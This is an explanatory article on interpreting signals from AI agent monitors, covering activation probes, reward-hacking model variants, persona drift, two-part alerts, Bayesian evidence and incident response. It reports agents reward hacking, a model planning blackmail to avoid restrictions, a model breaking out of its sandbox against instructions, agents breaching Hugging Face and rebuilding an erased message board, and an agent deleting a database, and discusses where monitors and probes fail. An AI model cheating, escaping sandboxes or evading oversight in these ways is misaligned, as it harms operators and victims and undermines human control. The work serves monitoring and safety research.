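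A team can separate an agent's tendency to attempt the act from its skill by recording whether the agent noticed the opportunity, whether it took a first step, how far it got and whether it succeeded. The team can also measure skill by giving each agent an authorised version of the same task in an isolated environment. If Astra succeeded in 60% of authorised runs and Sol in 15%, the team could divide each agent's unauthorised completion rate by its authorised success rate to estimate how often it attempts the act without permission. This assumes that an agent tries equally hard in both versions, so the team should compare the estimate with the attempts it observed.

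Even the attempt rate depends partly on capability, because an agent cannot attempt an attack it never thinks of. Zhang and colleagues therefore check whether an agent's written reasoning shows that it noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that acting would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. If all four are present and the agent acts anyway, they treat the case as a failure of values. If any are missing, the agent may not have understood the situation, or its written reasoning may be incomplete. An agent that behaves well only because it overlooks opportunities may become more dangerous when its developer upgrades the model, so a team should repeat the whole measurement for each new version.

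## Interpreting signals from inside the model

Testing an agent in many situations can take thousands of runs, and the result describes only its average behaviour. A monitor with access to the language model's internals can take a reading at every step, before the agent acts. But a high reading is hard to interpret, because the situation may be hazardous, the agent may be in a bad state that will soon pass, or this version of the agent may produce high readings in any situation.

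### Activations, probes and features

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns such a list into a score:

score = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*)

Each *a* is an activation and each *w* is a weight. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. With activations of 1.5 and −0.5, weights of 2 and 1, and *b* = −1, the total is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations on labelled texts and adjusts the weights until the scores separate the texts by label.

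The labels used to train a probe largely determine what a high score means. If the researcher labels requests as dangerous or harmless, the probe learns to recognise dangerous requests. If the labels record which of two models produced the text, the probe learns to tell the models apart, possibly from differences unrelated to danger.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features without using labels, and represents each list of activations as a combination of a few of those features. A researcher then works out what each feature responds to. This makes the model's internals easier to inspect but doesn't necessarily make a better monitor. *Rogue AI agents: is surface-level monitoring enough?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that simple probes on the raw activations were more accurate than probes on sparse-autoencoder features.

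Researchers can also find a direction by averaging the activations over each of two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. They then take a reading by measuring how far the current activations lie along that direction. They can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model is writing. Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, whereas a probe shows only that some information is present in the activations.

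For a given version of a model, activations depend only on the text so far, apart from small numerical differences. Two runs of the same task therefore produce the same readings until the agent happens to choose a different word or the environment returns a different reply. A reading taken before that point cannot predict which of the two runs will end in harm.

### Five variants of one model

The best worked example is *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, by Wilhelm and Kao. They trained five variants of Qwen on different proportions of harmless and reward-hacking examples. Control had only harmless examples, Mix05, Mix10 and Mix50 had increasing proportions of reward hacking, and Hack had only reward-hacking examples.

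The agents worked in a text-based environment to which the researchers had added explicit ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. At each step the agent reasoned and then acted. The monitor used the reasoning to predict whether the next action would be bad, using three kinds of information:

- *Activation:* a reward-hacking score for each token, summarised by its average, its final value and its trend.
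- *Entropy:* the model's uncertainty about its next token, summarised in the same way.
- *Context:* features such as the step number, the previous type of action, the amount of reasoning allowed and, where available, whether the environment offered a way to cheat.

The activation score comes from the method in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026), which applies a linear classifier to sparse-autoencoder features. The classifier was trained to tell Control from Hack, so a high score means the activations resemble the Hack variant's.

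The study judged each monitor by its average precision. This measure ranks all the steps from the highest score to the lowest, finds, for each step that turned out badly, the share of bad steps among those ranked at least as high, and averages these shares. A random ranking gives roughly the base rate, so the study reports the gain over that rate.

The monitors predicted two outcomes. A "bad action" was any invalid, counterproductive or otherwise undesirable action, and 53% of steps led to one. An "exploit" was an explicit attempt to cheat, and 2.5% of steps led to one. For bad actions, activation alone gained 0.020, while the full monitor, with all the internal signals and context, gained 0.164. For exploits, activation alone gained 0.109 and the full monitor gained 0.111.

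Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a monitor should interpret activations in light of uncertainty and context. Their results support this for bad actions, but context barely improved the prediction of exploits. Many of the bad actions were probably ordinary mistakes, since even Control took them in 43% of its steps. An operator worried about misconduct should therefore give more weight to the exploit results.

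The increase from entropy's 0.102 to the full monitor's 0.164 can't be attributed to context alone, because the full monitor also adds the activation signals. To measure what the internal signals add, a team would need to compare the full monitor with one that uses only context. Step numbers and previous actions are already in the log, so a probe is worth adding only if it improves on them.

The variants themselves show why a high reading is hard to interpret:

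| Variant | Steps | Average activation score | Bad actions | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,786 | 0.495 | 42.7% | 4 (0.1%) |
| Mix05 | 609 | 0.816 | 39.9% | 2 (0.3%) |
| Mix10 | 609 | 0.283 | 55.5% | 15 (2.5%) |
| Mix50 | 609 | 0.894 | 77.2% | 137 (22.5%) |
| Hack | 2,709 | 0.966 | 60.4% | 26 (1.0%) |

The published exploit rates, such as 45.0% for Mix50, appear to count each exploit twice, so the figures here are about half as large. The published rates imply 368 exploits, but the study lists 184 in 7,322 steps. In every variant, the rate for choosing an easy grader equals the rate for a category called "gameable hack", and the overall exploit rate is about the sum of the two. Counting each action once gives exactly 184. The correction does not change the ranking of the variants.

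Hack had the highest average score but exploited less than a twentieth as often as Mix50, and less often than Mix10, which had the lowest score. Control scored close to 0.5, although the researchers had trained the classifier to separate it from Hack. This suggests that the score shifted when the models began to work as agents.

In other model families too, variants with higher scores did not consistently have higher exploit rates. Llama's Hack variant had an average score of 0.751 and no exploits. For Falcon, another open model, the harmless variant scored 0.075 but had a published exploit rate of 4.3%, while Mix10 scored 0.849 and had no exploits.

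A high average score in this study mainly reflects how a version was trained. That is a lasting property, but it is not a standing disposition as defined here, because the score does not reliably indicate how often the version cheats. The direction does have some influence on behaviour, since steering against it reduced the reward that Mix10 and Mix50 earned by cheating in some settings, but not all.

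### Recognising the agent or the moment

Wilhelm and Kao pooled the steps of all five variants to train and test their monitors. They kept all the steps of an episode on the same side of the split, so no monitor was tested on an episode it had been trained on. But each variant could appear on both sides, and Mix50 supplied 137 of the 184 exploits from 8% of the steps. A monitor could therefore score well by recognising Mix50, even if it could not predict when Mix50 would cheat.

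By a rough calculation, a monitor given only the name of the running variant, and ranking variants by their rates in the table, would gain about 0.16 for exploits, more than any monitor in the study. If it flagged the riskiest 20% of steps, it would catch about 154 of the 184 exploits, compared with 125 for the activation score. For bad actions, it would gain about 0.1, roughly the same as entropy. The full monitor's gain of 0.164 is clearly higher, so it must also be using something that changes from step to step.

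A monitor can be good at between-agent prediction, which identifies the agents that are more likely to do harm, but useless at within-agent prediction, which identifies when a given agent is more likely to do harm. Suppose agents A and B from the earlier table work only in ordinary situations, where A commits harmful acts in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and B in 10. A probe always gives A a reading of 0.3 and B a reading of 0.7. If the agents do equal numbers of tasks, a randomly chosen harmful task will have a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. When both tasks come from the same agent, the readings always tie, so the figure is 50%, the same as guessing.

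A regression can estimate the two kinds of prediction separately:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁*m* + *b*₂(*x* − *m*)

Here *p* is the probability that the next action is harmful, *x* is the reading at this step, and *m* is the agent's average reading. The coefficient *b*₁ shows whether agents with higher averages do more harm, and *b*₂ shows whether an agent does more harm when its reading is above its own average. The two coefficients can have opposite signs. With five variants, the team has only five averages for estimating *b*₁, however many steps each variant takes. The team should also calculate *m* on the same mix of tasks for every agent, or *m* will partly measure exposure.

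Wilhelm and Kao report some results for each variant separately, and these are free of the pooling problem:

| Variant | Outcome predicted | Best signal | Base rate | Average precision | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Bad action | Activation | 34% | 0.419 | 133 |
| Mix05 | Bad action | Entropy | 37% | 0.493 | 32 |
| Mix10 | Bad action | Combined | 66% | 0.841 | 57 |
| Mix50 | Bad action | Combined | 79% | 0.947 | 69 |
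| Hack | Bad action | Combined | 50% | 0.688 | 193 |
| Mix50 | Exploit | Activation | 47% | 0.796 | 39 |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the study that activations can reflect the moment as well as the variant. (Its base rate is higher than Mix50's overall 22.5% because each row covers only one setting for the amount of reasoning.) But every row shows the best of many combinations of signal and setting, chosen after the results were in, so all the figures are optimistic. The exploit result is based on 39 cases, and a similar row for Mix10 has only five.

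Operators cannot rely on a pooled accuracy figure alone to judge a probe. An operator who runs a single version needs within-agent accuracy, because every step comes from the same agent. Those choosing between versions need between-agent accuracy and should test the probe on versions that weren't used to train it.

### Signals of a hazardous situation

Some probes are designed to measure the situation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on invented conversations, using activations from the 31st of 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them on quite different material, including medical records and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

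A probe scores each token, so the researchers had to combine the scores. Methods that used the whole conversation generally did best, and using only the last token did poorly. The best probes ranked a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time on average. They did about as well as a medium-sized language model used as the monitor, with roughly a millionth of the computation, because the monitored model has already produced the activations they read.

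The probes performed less well when false alarms had to be rare. With 1% of low-stakes conversations wrongly flagged, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 43 and wrongly flag 99. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, with a model that uses more compute checking the uncertain cases. Performance in deployment could also be worse, because the researchers removed ambiguous conversations from the tests and used GPT-4o to label the rest.

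A high reading on this probe is evidence that the situation is hazardous. It does not indicate whether the agent will behave badly, since a careful and a reckless agent can both give medical advice. The reading also depends on how the model interprets the text. One user asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit, and the probe classified the request as high-stakes. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the classification changed to low-stakes. Phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could cause the probe to misclassify a high-stakes request as low-stakes.

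Probes for tool use seem to belong in the same category. *Rogue AI agents: is surface-level monitoring enough?* describes probes that predicted the risk of a tool call with about 90% accuracy in two open models. The features behind those predictions concerned password changes, access permissions and security settings, all of which describe the agent's situation. The post raises the possibility that such probes partly recover evidence already in the text. If they do, they can still be useful as low-compute hazard detectors, but a team should not treat them as a measure of the agent's intentions.

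Hazard readings from agents built on different models are hard to compare because each model needs its own probe. A team can get a common scale by running every agent's transcript through one fixed model with one fixed probe. This would lose most of the reduction in computation, but differences in scores could no longer come from differences between probes. The next-step scores built from external features also avoid this problem because they don't need activations.

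### Signals of a passing state

Anthropic's work on emotion concepts is the clearest example of a signal that changes from moment to moment. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one direction, or emotion vector, per emotion. A high reading does not imply that the model feels anything.

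The readings mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current text. In one coding session, the "desperate" reading rose when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid restrictions, the reading rose as the model planned the blackmail and fell when the model later answered a friendly email.

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a linear probe on conversations in which a character had an emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. The probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, its highest readings came from passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training data. A lasting state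 may still exist in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

The passing state comes largely from the situation. The researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. Versions with higher "desperate" readings tended to produce more blackmail, even when the reading came from text that was identical in all 50 runs. Such a reading helps predict which prompt is dangerous but not which run will end in blackmail. Steering provides better evidence that the state itself matters. Strengthening the "desperate" vector substantially raised the rate of blackmail with the prompt unchanged, and strengthening "calm" reduced it.

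A monitor also has to record whose words a reading comes from. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" reading rose while the model was still processing the user's message, which Anthropic interprets as the model's assessment of the situation. The same vector can thus indicate a hazard when measured on the user's words and a state of the agent when measured on the agent's words.

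Other work uses a model's activations during reasoning to predict how that reasoning will end. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, a linear probe on those activations outperformed all text-only methods at predicting whether the final answer would be safe. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* found that a probe's scores over the whole course of reasoning distinguished future behaviour better than a single score. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* divides misalignment into 18 indicators and trains linear probes to detect them. These signals concern what the model is doing at the time, so they fit the passing-state reading best. But a probe that only recognises dangerous requests could also predict unsafe answers, so a test should compare safe and unsafe runs of the same request. There is also no universal warning pattern, as Wilhelm and Kao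 found that their reward-hacking score did not consistently rise before risky actions.

### Drift over a conversation or session

A state can also last for many turns. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model has moved from its usual persona, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. They then subtracted the average activations for the fully acted roles from those for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

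The models stayed close to the default during coding and other bounded tasks, but drifted away from it when they talked with emotionally vulnerable users or were asked about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted further as the conversation went on and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range along the axis mitigated this.

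A conversation can change a model's position on the axis, so a low reading supports the interpretation that the model is in a passing state, even if the reading persists for an hour. But if one version of a model moves away from the default much more than another in the same set of conversations, its greater tendency to drift is part of its disposition. Distance from the default isn't harmful in itself, since a model playing a bard is far from it and usually harmless.

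*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found drift in coding sessions, which seems to contradict Lu and colleagues. To leave the original session undisturbed, they copied a long session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. The tested model might say it has no preferences after filler but choose Python after a real session.

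In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than with filler. The drift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Coding agents replace earlier parts of a session with a summary to save space, but doing this did not reliably remove the drift. A short exchange reminding the model how to respond restored its usual manner in nearly all the models measured.

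The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Lu and colleagues measured activations during conversations, while Ding and colleagues measured answers after agent sessions of up to thousands of steps. Ding and colleagues say they do not assume that any internal persona changed. Unrelated or shuffled sessions had a similar effect, so the drift seems to come from having real work in the context rather than from the history of one session. The weights stayed the same and a reminder could reverse the change, which supports the view that the drift is a temporary effect of the situation.

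The consequences were also mixed. A long session made later tool calls on the same task more accurate, which the researchers attribute to the useful information it contained. Long conversations without tools led some models to ignore format instructions and write much longer answers. A disposition measured only in fresh conversations may therefore not describe an agent that spends most of its time far into long sessions, so some measurements should be taken there too. These results don't show that drifted agents do more harm.

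### When a signal can indicate a disposition

Persona vectors come closest to a signal of lasting disposition. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lu and colleagues, found that directions in a model's activations can govern character traits, and that training can shift a model's character along those directions, often unexpectedly. A shift caused by training stays in the weights until someone trains the model again. If a new version's average reading on a trait is higher than the old version's over the same broad set of prompts, the difference is evidence of a lasting change. The comparison needs many prompts because a single answer may have a high reading only because its prompt asked for that manner.

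A team can find out which interpretation fits its signal by holding different things constant. It can isolate the effect of the version by giving several versions the same recorded text and comparing their readings. It can isolate the effect of the situation by running one version in matched worlds. To isolate the effect of the passing state, it can repeat one task with one version and compare the runs that ended in harm with those that did not, using readings from before the harmful act.

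If a probe averages 0.2 in clean copies of a task and 0.6 in copies with a stray password, for both the old and new versions of the model, the reading mainly reflects the hazard. If it averages 0.2 for the old version and 0.5 for the new one in every copy, it reflects the version. If readings for the same version and copy range from 0.1 to 0.9, and harm mostly follows the high ones, the probe is tracking the agent's state. Real signals will usually be a mixture, so the team should report all three comparisons. It also has to use the same probe throughout the first comparison. Two versions of one model can usually share a probe, but training may change what a direction represents, as the odd scores for Control and Mix10 suggest.

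Even a consistent difference between versions does not establish that the new one is more dangerous. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to convince decision-makers unless behaviour supports it fairly directly. The Hack variant shows why they should be cautious. It had the highest activation score of the five, so an auditor who relied on the score would have rejected it and might have approved Mix10, which cheated more than twice as often. A higher reading in a new version is a good reason to test its behaviour before deploying it, and can suggest which situations to test.

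## Writing alerts and choosing a response

An alert first has to help someone decide whether to hold the agent's next action. That decision doesn't depend on the cause. An operator should hold an action when:

next-step risk × cost of the harm > cost of the delay

If a deletion would cost $50,000 and a ten-minute review costs $50, any call with a next-step risk above 0.1% is worth holding for review, assuming the reviewer would catch the mistake. A single risk score is enough for this decision because the threshold is the same whether the risk comes from an exposed token or a reckless agent.

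Once the action is on hold, the operator has to decide whether to change the environment, restrict the agent or do both, and that depends on the cause. A single score is little help with this decision. Under Zhang and colleagues' default weights for scoring skill calls, a very powerful skill used for a mostly harmless request (rescaled scores of 1.0 for capability and 0.2 for activation) gets a combined score of 0.64. A more limited skill used in a very dangerous context (0.35 and 1.0) gets the same score. The operator might respond to the first call by narrowing permissions, but needs to stop the second.

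### A two-part alert

A two-part alert reports the hazard of the situation separately from the evidence about the agent, along with the harm at stake and the uncertainty of each entry. The table compares a two-part alert with a single-score alert for an invented event similar to the one at PocketOS. In the invented event, an agent on a staging job has hit a blocked login, found a root-level token and proposed a call that would delete a database.

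| | Single-score alert | Two-part alert | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Not reported | High hazard. The token is readable, and one call can delete both data and backups. In tests of this set-up, four other agents proposed such a call in 2% to 5% of runs. | Moderate. The tests used a different cloud provider. |
| Agent | "Version 4.2 attempted a destructive action" | Weak evidence of a risk-prone version. It searched unrelated files and did not ask for help. It had no confirmed harmful acts in 800 earlier tasks, of which 60 were hazardous. | High. This is one event, and the blocked login may have prompted the search. |
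| Harm | "Critical" | Permanent loss of customer data. | Moderate. A separate copy of the backups may exist. |
| Overall | 0.94 | No combined score. The monitor has held the call. | |

Someone who received only the single-score alert would probably suspend version 4.2. With the two-part alert, they would be more likely to deal with the token first, which the next agent could also find.

In a two-part alert, the entry about harm can include the stakes of an action and whether anyone can reverse it, which are two of the three factors in Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The third factor, "affordances", is what an agent's design enables it to do, such as remember earlier sessions, so it belongs in the entry about the agent.

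An alert needs to state uncertainty about the cause separately, because people often know which agent acted long before they know why. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies criminology to AI incidents and grades the evidence for 16 groups of incidents and experiments. It rates confidence that an AI agent performed the actions as at least partly high for 14 groups, but confidence in the explanation as high for only one, an economic experiment on pricing.

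An alert should date its explanation and link to any later revision, because outdated explanations can keep circulating. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached real organisations' systems during security exercises, and in July 2026 it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent.) Anthropic based this partly on the models' written reasoning that they were in a simulation. It has since revised its explanation, having concluded by September that the reasoning was biased towards concluding that the situation was simulated. In December, a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, still reported that Anthropic mainly blamed harness and operational failures.

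### What one harmful act implies about the agent

Suppose an operator has a new agent version that behaves like either A or B from the earlier table, and that one in ten such versions has turned out to be like B. The odds of type B are 1 to 9. After a harmful act, Bayes' rule gives:

new odds of B = old odds of B × (B's rate / A's rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the harmful act is from a type B agent than from a type A agent. In ordinary situations, B commits 10 harmful acts per 1,000 tasks and A commits 1, so the ratio is 10. The odds become 10 to 9, a 53% chance that the agent is type B. In hazardous situations, B commits 40 and A commits 20, so the ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 9, an 18% chance. Even type A does harm fairly often in hazardous situations, so a harmful act there is weaker evidence that the agent is type B.

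The answer changes if the alert omits the situation or if nobody has checked the alert. The next table uses the imperfect monitor from the section on alert counts.

| Event | A, per 1,000 tasks | B, per 1,000 tasks | Likelihood ratio | Chance of type B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful act, ordinary situation | 1 | 10 | 10 | 53% |
| Harmful act, hazardous situation | 20 | 40 | 2 | 18% |
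| Harmful act, situation not recorded (half of tasks hazardous) | 10.5 | 25 | 2.4 | 21% |
| Unchecked alert, ordinary situation | 5.8 | 13 | 2.2 | 20% |
| Unchecked alert, hazardous situation | 65 | 80 | 1.2 | 12% |

An unchecked alert in a hazardous situation is almost no evidence about the agent, because most such alerts are false alarms for either type.

A harmful act can be stronger evidence in a hazardous situation than in an ordinary one. If B committed 400 harmful acts per 1,000 hazardous tasks, the likelihood ratio there would be 20, and one act would raise the chance of type B to 69%. The ratios have to come from tests of several agents in both kinds of situation. The result also depends heavily on the starting chance. With the original rates, if only 1% of versions were type B, a harmful act would raise the chance to 9% in an ordinary situation and 2% in a hazardous one. It is therefore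 better to include the likelihood ratio in the alert, so that a reader with a different starting chance can redo the calculation.

An operator who updates only when an alert arrives will become too suspicious of every agent, because uneventful tasks are evidence too. After 100 clean tasks in ordinary situations, the chance that an agent is type B falls from 10% to about 4%. After 100 in hazardous situations, it falls to about 1%, because a type B agent would probably have done some harm by then. For these two types, it takes about 34 clean hazardous tasks to cancel out one harmful act in a hazardous situation, and about 254 clean ordinary tasks to cancel out one in an ordinary situation.

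### Several alerts from one episode

Suppose a monitor raises three alerts in one ordinary episode because the agent opened a forbidden file, copied a token and used it. Applying the ratio of 10 once for each alert gives odds of 1,000 to 9, or a 99% chance that the agent is type B. This calculation is wrong unless the three acts are independent for an agent of a given type. If an agent that opens the file always goes on to copy and use the token, the last two alerts add no evidence, and the chance stays at 53%.

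The ratio for a second alert should compare how likely each type is to trigger it after triggering the first. If B continues to a second harmful act in 60% of episodes that have a first, and A does in 50%, the second alert has a ratio of 1.2 and raises the chance that the agent is B from 53% to 57%. Alerts within an episode usually share a cause, such as a planted email or a bad momentary state, and an agent's first act can also make the environment more dangerous for its later ones. A monitoring team should therefore normally group the alerts from an episode and update once.

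Separate episodes can also share a cause. In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the agents were instances of one model and may have reacted alike to the same messages. The 700 agents therefore provide far fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence about the model. By contrast, two harmful acts in unrelated ordinary tasks would raise the chance of type B from 10% to 92%.

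### Responses to a hazard

When the situation is the main cause, the operator should hold the action, remove the affordance that allows it or require human approval. Situational crime prevention is a useful model. It changes the settings in which crimes happen instead of trying to change the offenders. It makes crimes harder or riskier to commit, reduces rewards and provocations, and removes excuses.

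For PocketOS, keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have made the deletion harder. A simple way to request the right credential would have made the blocked login less of a provocation, and an instruction that staging work never authorises changes to production would have removed an excuse.

Lemieux and Abouzeid also use the approach to identify who could have acted. A handler controls the offender, a place manager controls the setting and a guardian protects the target. In the Hugging Face case, no monitor was checking the agents' reasoning, an internal package repository gave them a route to the internet, and Hugging Face's security system detected the activity but did not alert the staff on call. An alert about a hazard should go to whoever can remove the hazard, possibly a supplier or an evaluation partner.

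A known problem with situational prevention is displacement, where offenders blocked from one route switch to another. OpenAI erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt the repository on 4 July, but agents had set it up again by 8 July. After closing a route, an operator should therefore count harmful acts by every route, not just that one.

The evidence for applying this model to agents is still limited. Lemieux and Abouzeid study incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, without comparable cases in which nothing went wrong, and they claim only that the approach is plausible. The model also leaves out the offender's motives by design, so operators cannot use it to tell whether a version is unusually risk-prone.

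### Responses to a disposition

If the evidence suggests that the agent itself is risk-prone, the operator should restrict or withdraw that version in every deployment and have it retrained. If the tendency comes from the system prompt rather than the weights, editing the prompt may be enough.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a response. The company was using a public programming contest to test a model designed to work for long periods. The model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up.

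The conflicting instructions and weak sandbox were hazards in the situation, but the comparison with earlier models is evidence about the new version itself. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, trained it to remember instructions during long sessions, built new tests from its failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. OpenAI changed several things at once, so this result can't show how much the retraining contributed.

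If the cause is only a momentary state, restarting the session from a clean copy may be enough. If the state recurs in the same version across many situations, the operator should treat it as part of that version's disposition.

### The cost of treating the wrong cause

Suppose an agent works in ten environments that all contain the same hazard and does 1,000 tasks in each. An alert arrives from one of them. The expected number of harmful acts in the next 10,000 tasks depends on the agent and the response:

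| Response | Agent is type A | Agent is type B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 400 |
| Replace it everywhere with a type A version | 200 | 200 |
| Remove the hazard from the flagged environment | 181 | 370 |
| Remove the hazard from all ten environments | 10 | 100 |

Replacing a type A agent doesn't help, because its successor will face the same hazard, and the operator loses the record built up on the old version. If the agent is type B, it can still do harm in the other nine environments after the operator repairs the flagged one. In this example, removing the hazard everywhere is better than replacing even a type B agent, but an operator can rarely find every hazard.

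Real deployments can also combine a dangerous situation with a risk-prone agent. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. Replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would have helped a great deal, but a 30% rate is still far too high to leave the environment unchanged.

### When the cause is unknown

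When an alert fires, the operator often can't tell which column of the table applies, so it makes sense to contain the incident first and decide on the cause later. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. At least the first step of the response should therefore be automatic.

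National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises voluntary practices that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies recommend shutting down the affected runs automatically, pausing similar agents, revoking any credentials the agents accessed and preserving the evidence. Before restarting, the organisation should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Revoking credentials matters because an agent can act through many connected services. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, workshop participants thought isolating a single machine might not contain the agent.

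The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, and they treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. This distinguishes an attack from an agent that departs from its task by itself, but it is too simple for judging an agent's disposition. In BackDrop, prompt injection made some models fail far more tasks than others, so whether an agent obeys planted text depends partly on the agent.

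Containment can also go too far. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that when responders cannot see why a system acted or how far the effects extend, they may suspend much more than they need to. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking production, and to work out the consequences of doing nothing. A pause on similar agents should have an end date, or it may become a withdrawal that nobody has justified.

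### Thresholds and alert fatigue

A fixed limit on alerts penalises agents that do dangerous work. In the earlier example, A produced about 59 alerts per 1,000 tasks and B about 20, because A did most of the hazardous work. A rule that suspends any agent with more than 40 alerts per 1,000 tasks would remove A and keep B. Operators might then stop giving hazardous work to their safest agents to keep them in service.

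The team can set a fairer threshold by comparing an agent's alerts with the number a type A agent would produce on the same tasks. Epidemiologists call this indirect standardization. The expected number is 59 for A's tasks, which matches A's actual count, and 12 for B's tasks, on which B produced 1.7 times as many. An excess as large as B's would occur by chance about 2% of the time, which is a good reason to test B further but not to withdraw it. The team should still count only hazards present at the start of each task.

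Reviewers who keep dismissing false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. About 86% of A's alerts in ordinary situations and 75% of those in hazardous ones are false. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and later tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

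A two-part alert takes longer to read than a single score, so sending every alert in full to the person on call would worsen alert fatigue. Only urgent cases should interrupt someone, and the severity of the harm should count as much as its probability in deciding which cases are urgent. Evidence about the agent can go into a file for each version, which someone reviews weekly or when the evidence passes a set level.

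### What developers disclose about their own monitoring

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published the most detailed account of how a developer monitors its own agents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* summarises it. Activation probes first screen the model's internal activity, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. A random 5% of unflagged activity also goes on for review, which should help OpenAI estimate what the probes miss. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an AI investigator reconstructs the events, and for sensitive work a further stage compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records.

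High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. In a replay of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that this result has not been independently validated. In a real case in September, monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model was reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing the incident three minutes later. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened security.

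The system's separate security and alignment investigators are the closest it has to a two-part alert. The security investigator looks for incidents that need intervention, and the alignment investigator for behaviour worth studying. This separates cases by urgency and purpose but not by cause, since a sandbox escape needs intervention whether the sandbox was weak or the agent was unusually reckless. Alignment reviewers also compare reports to find recurring patterns, which could reveal a disposition. But a pattern can also recur because many agents meet the same hazard, so the reviewers would need to know how often each agent version met it.

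OpenAI's responses cover both causes. The company expanded its monitoring and paused training. It also moved untrusted code into stronger sandboxes and changed its network so that one compromised workload cannot reach the internet by itself, SecurityWeek reports.

Anthropic has published less about its alerts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes extending offline monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. Offline monitoring examines work after it is done, so it can add to a version's record but cannot hold an action. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and it has asked outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of best practices. These measures mainly address the conditions in which agents run.

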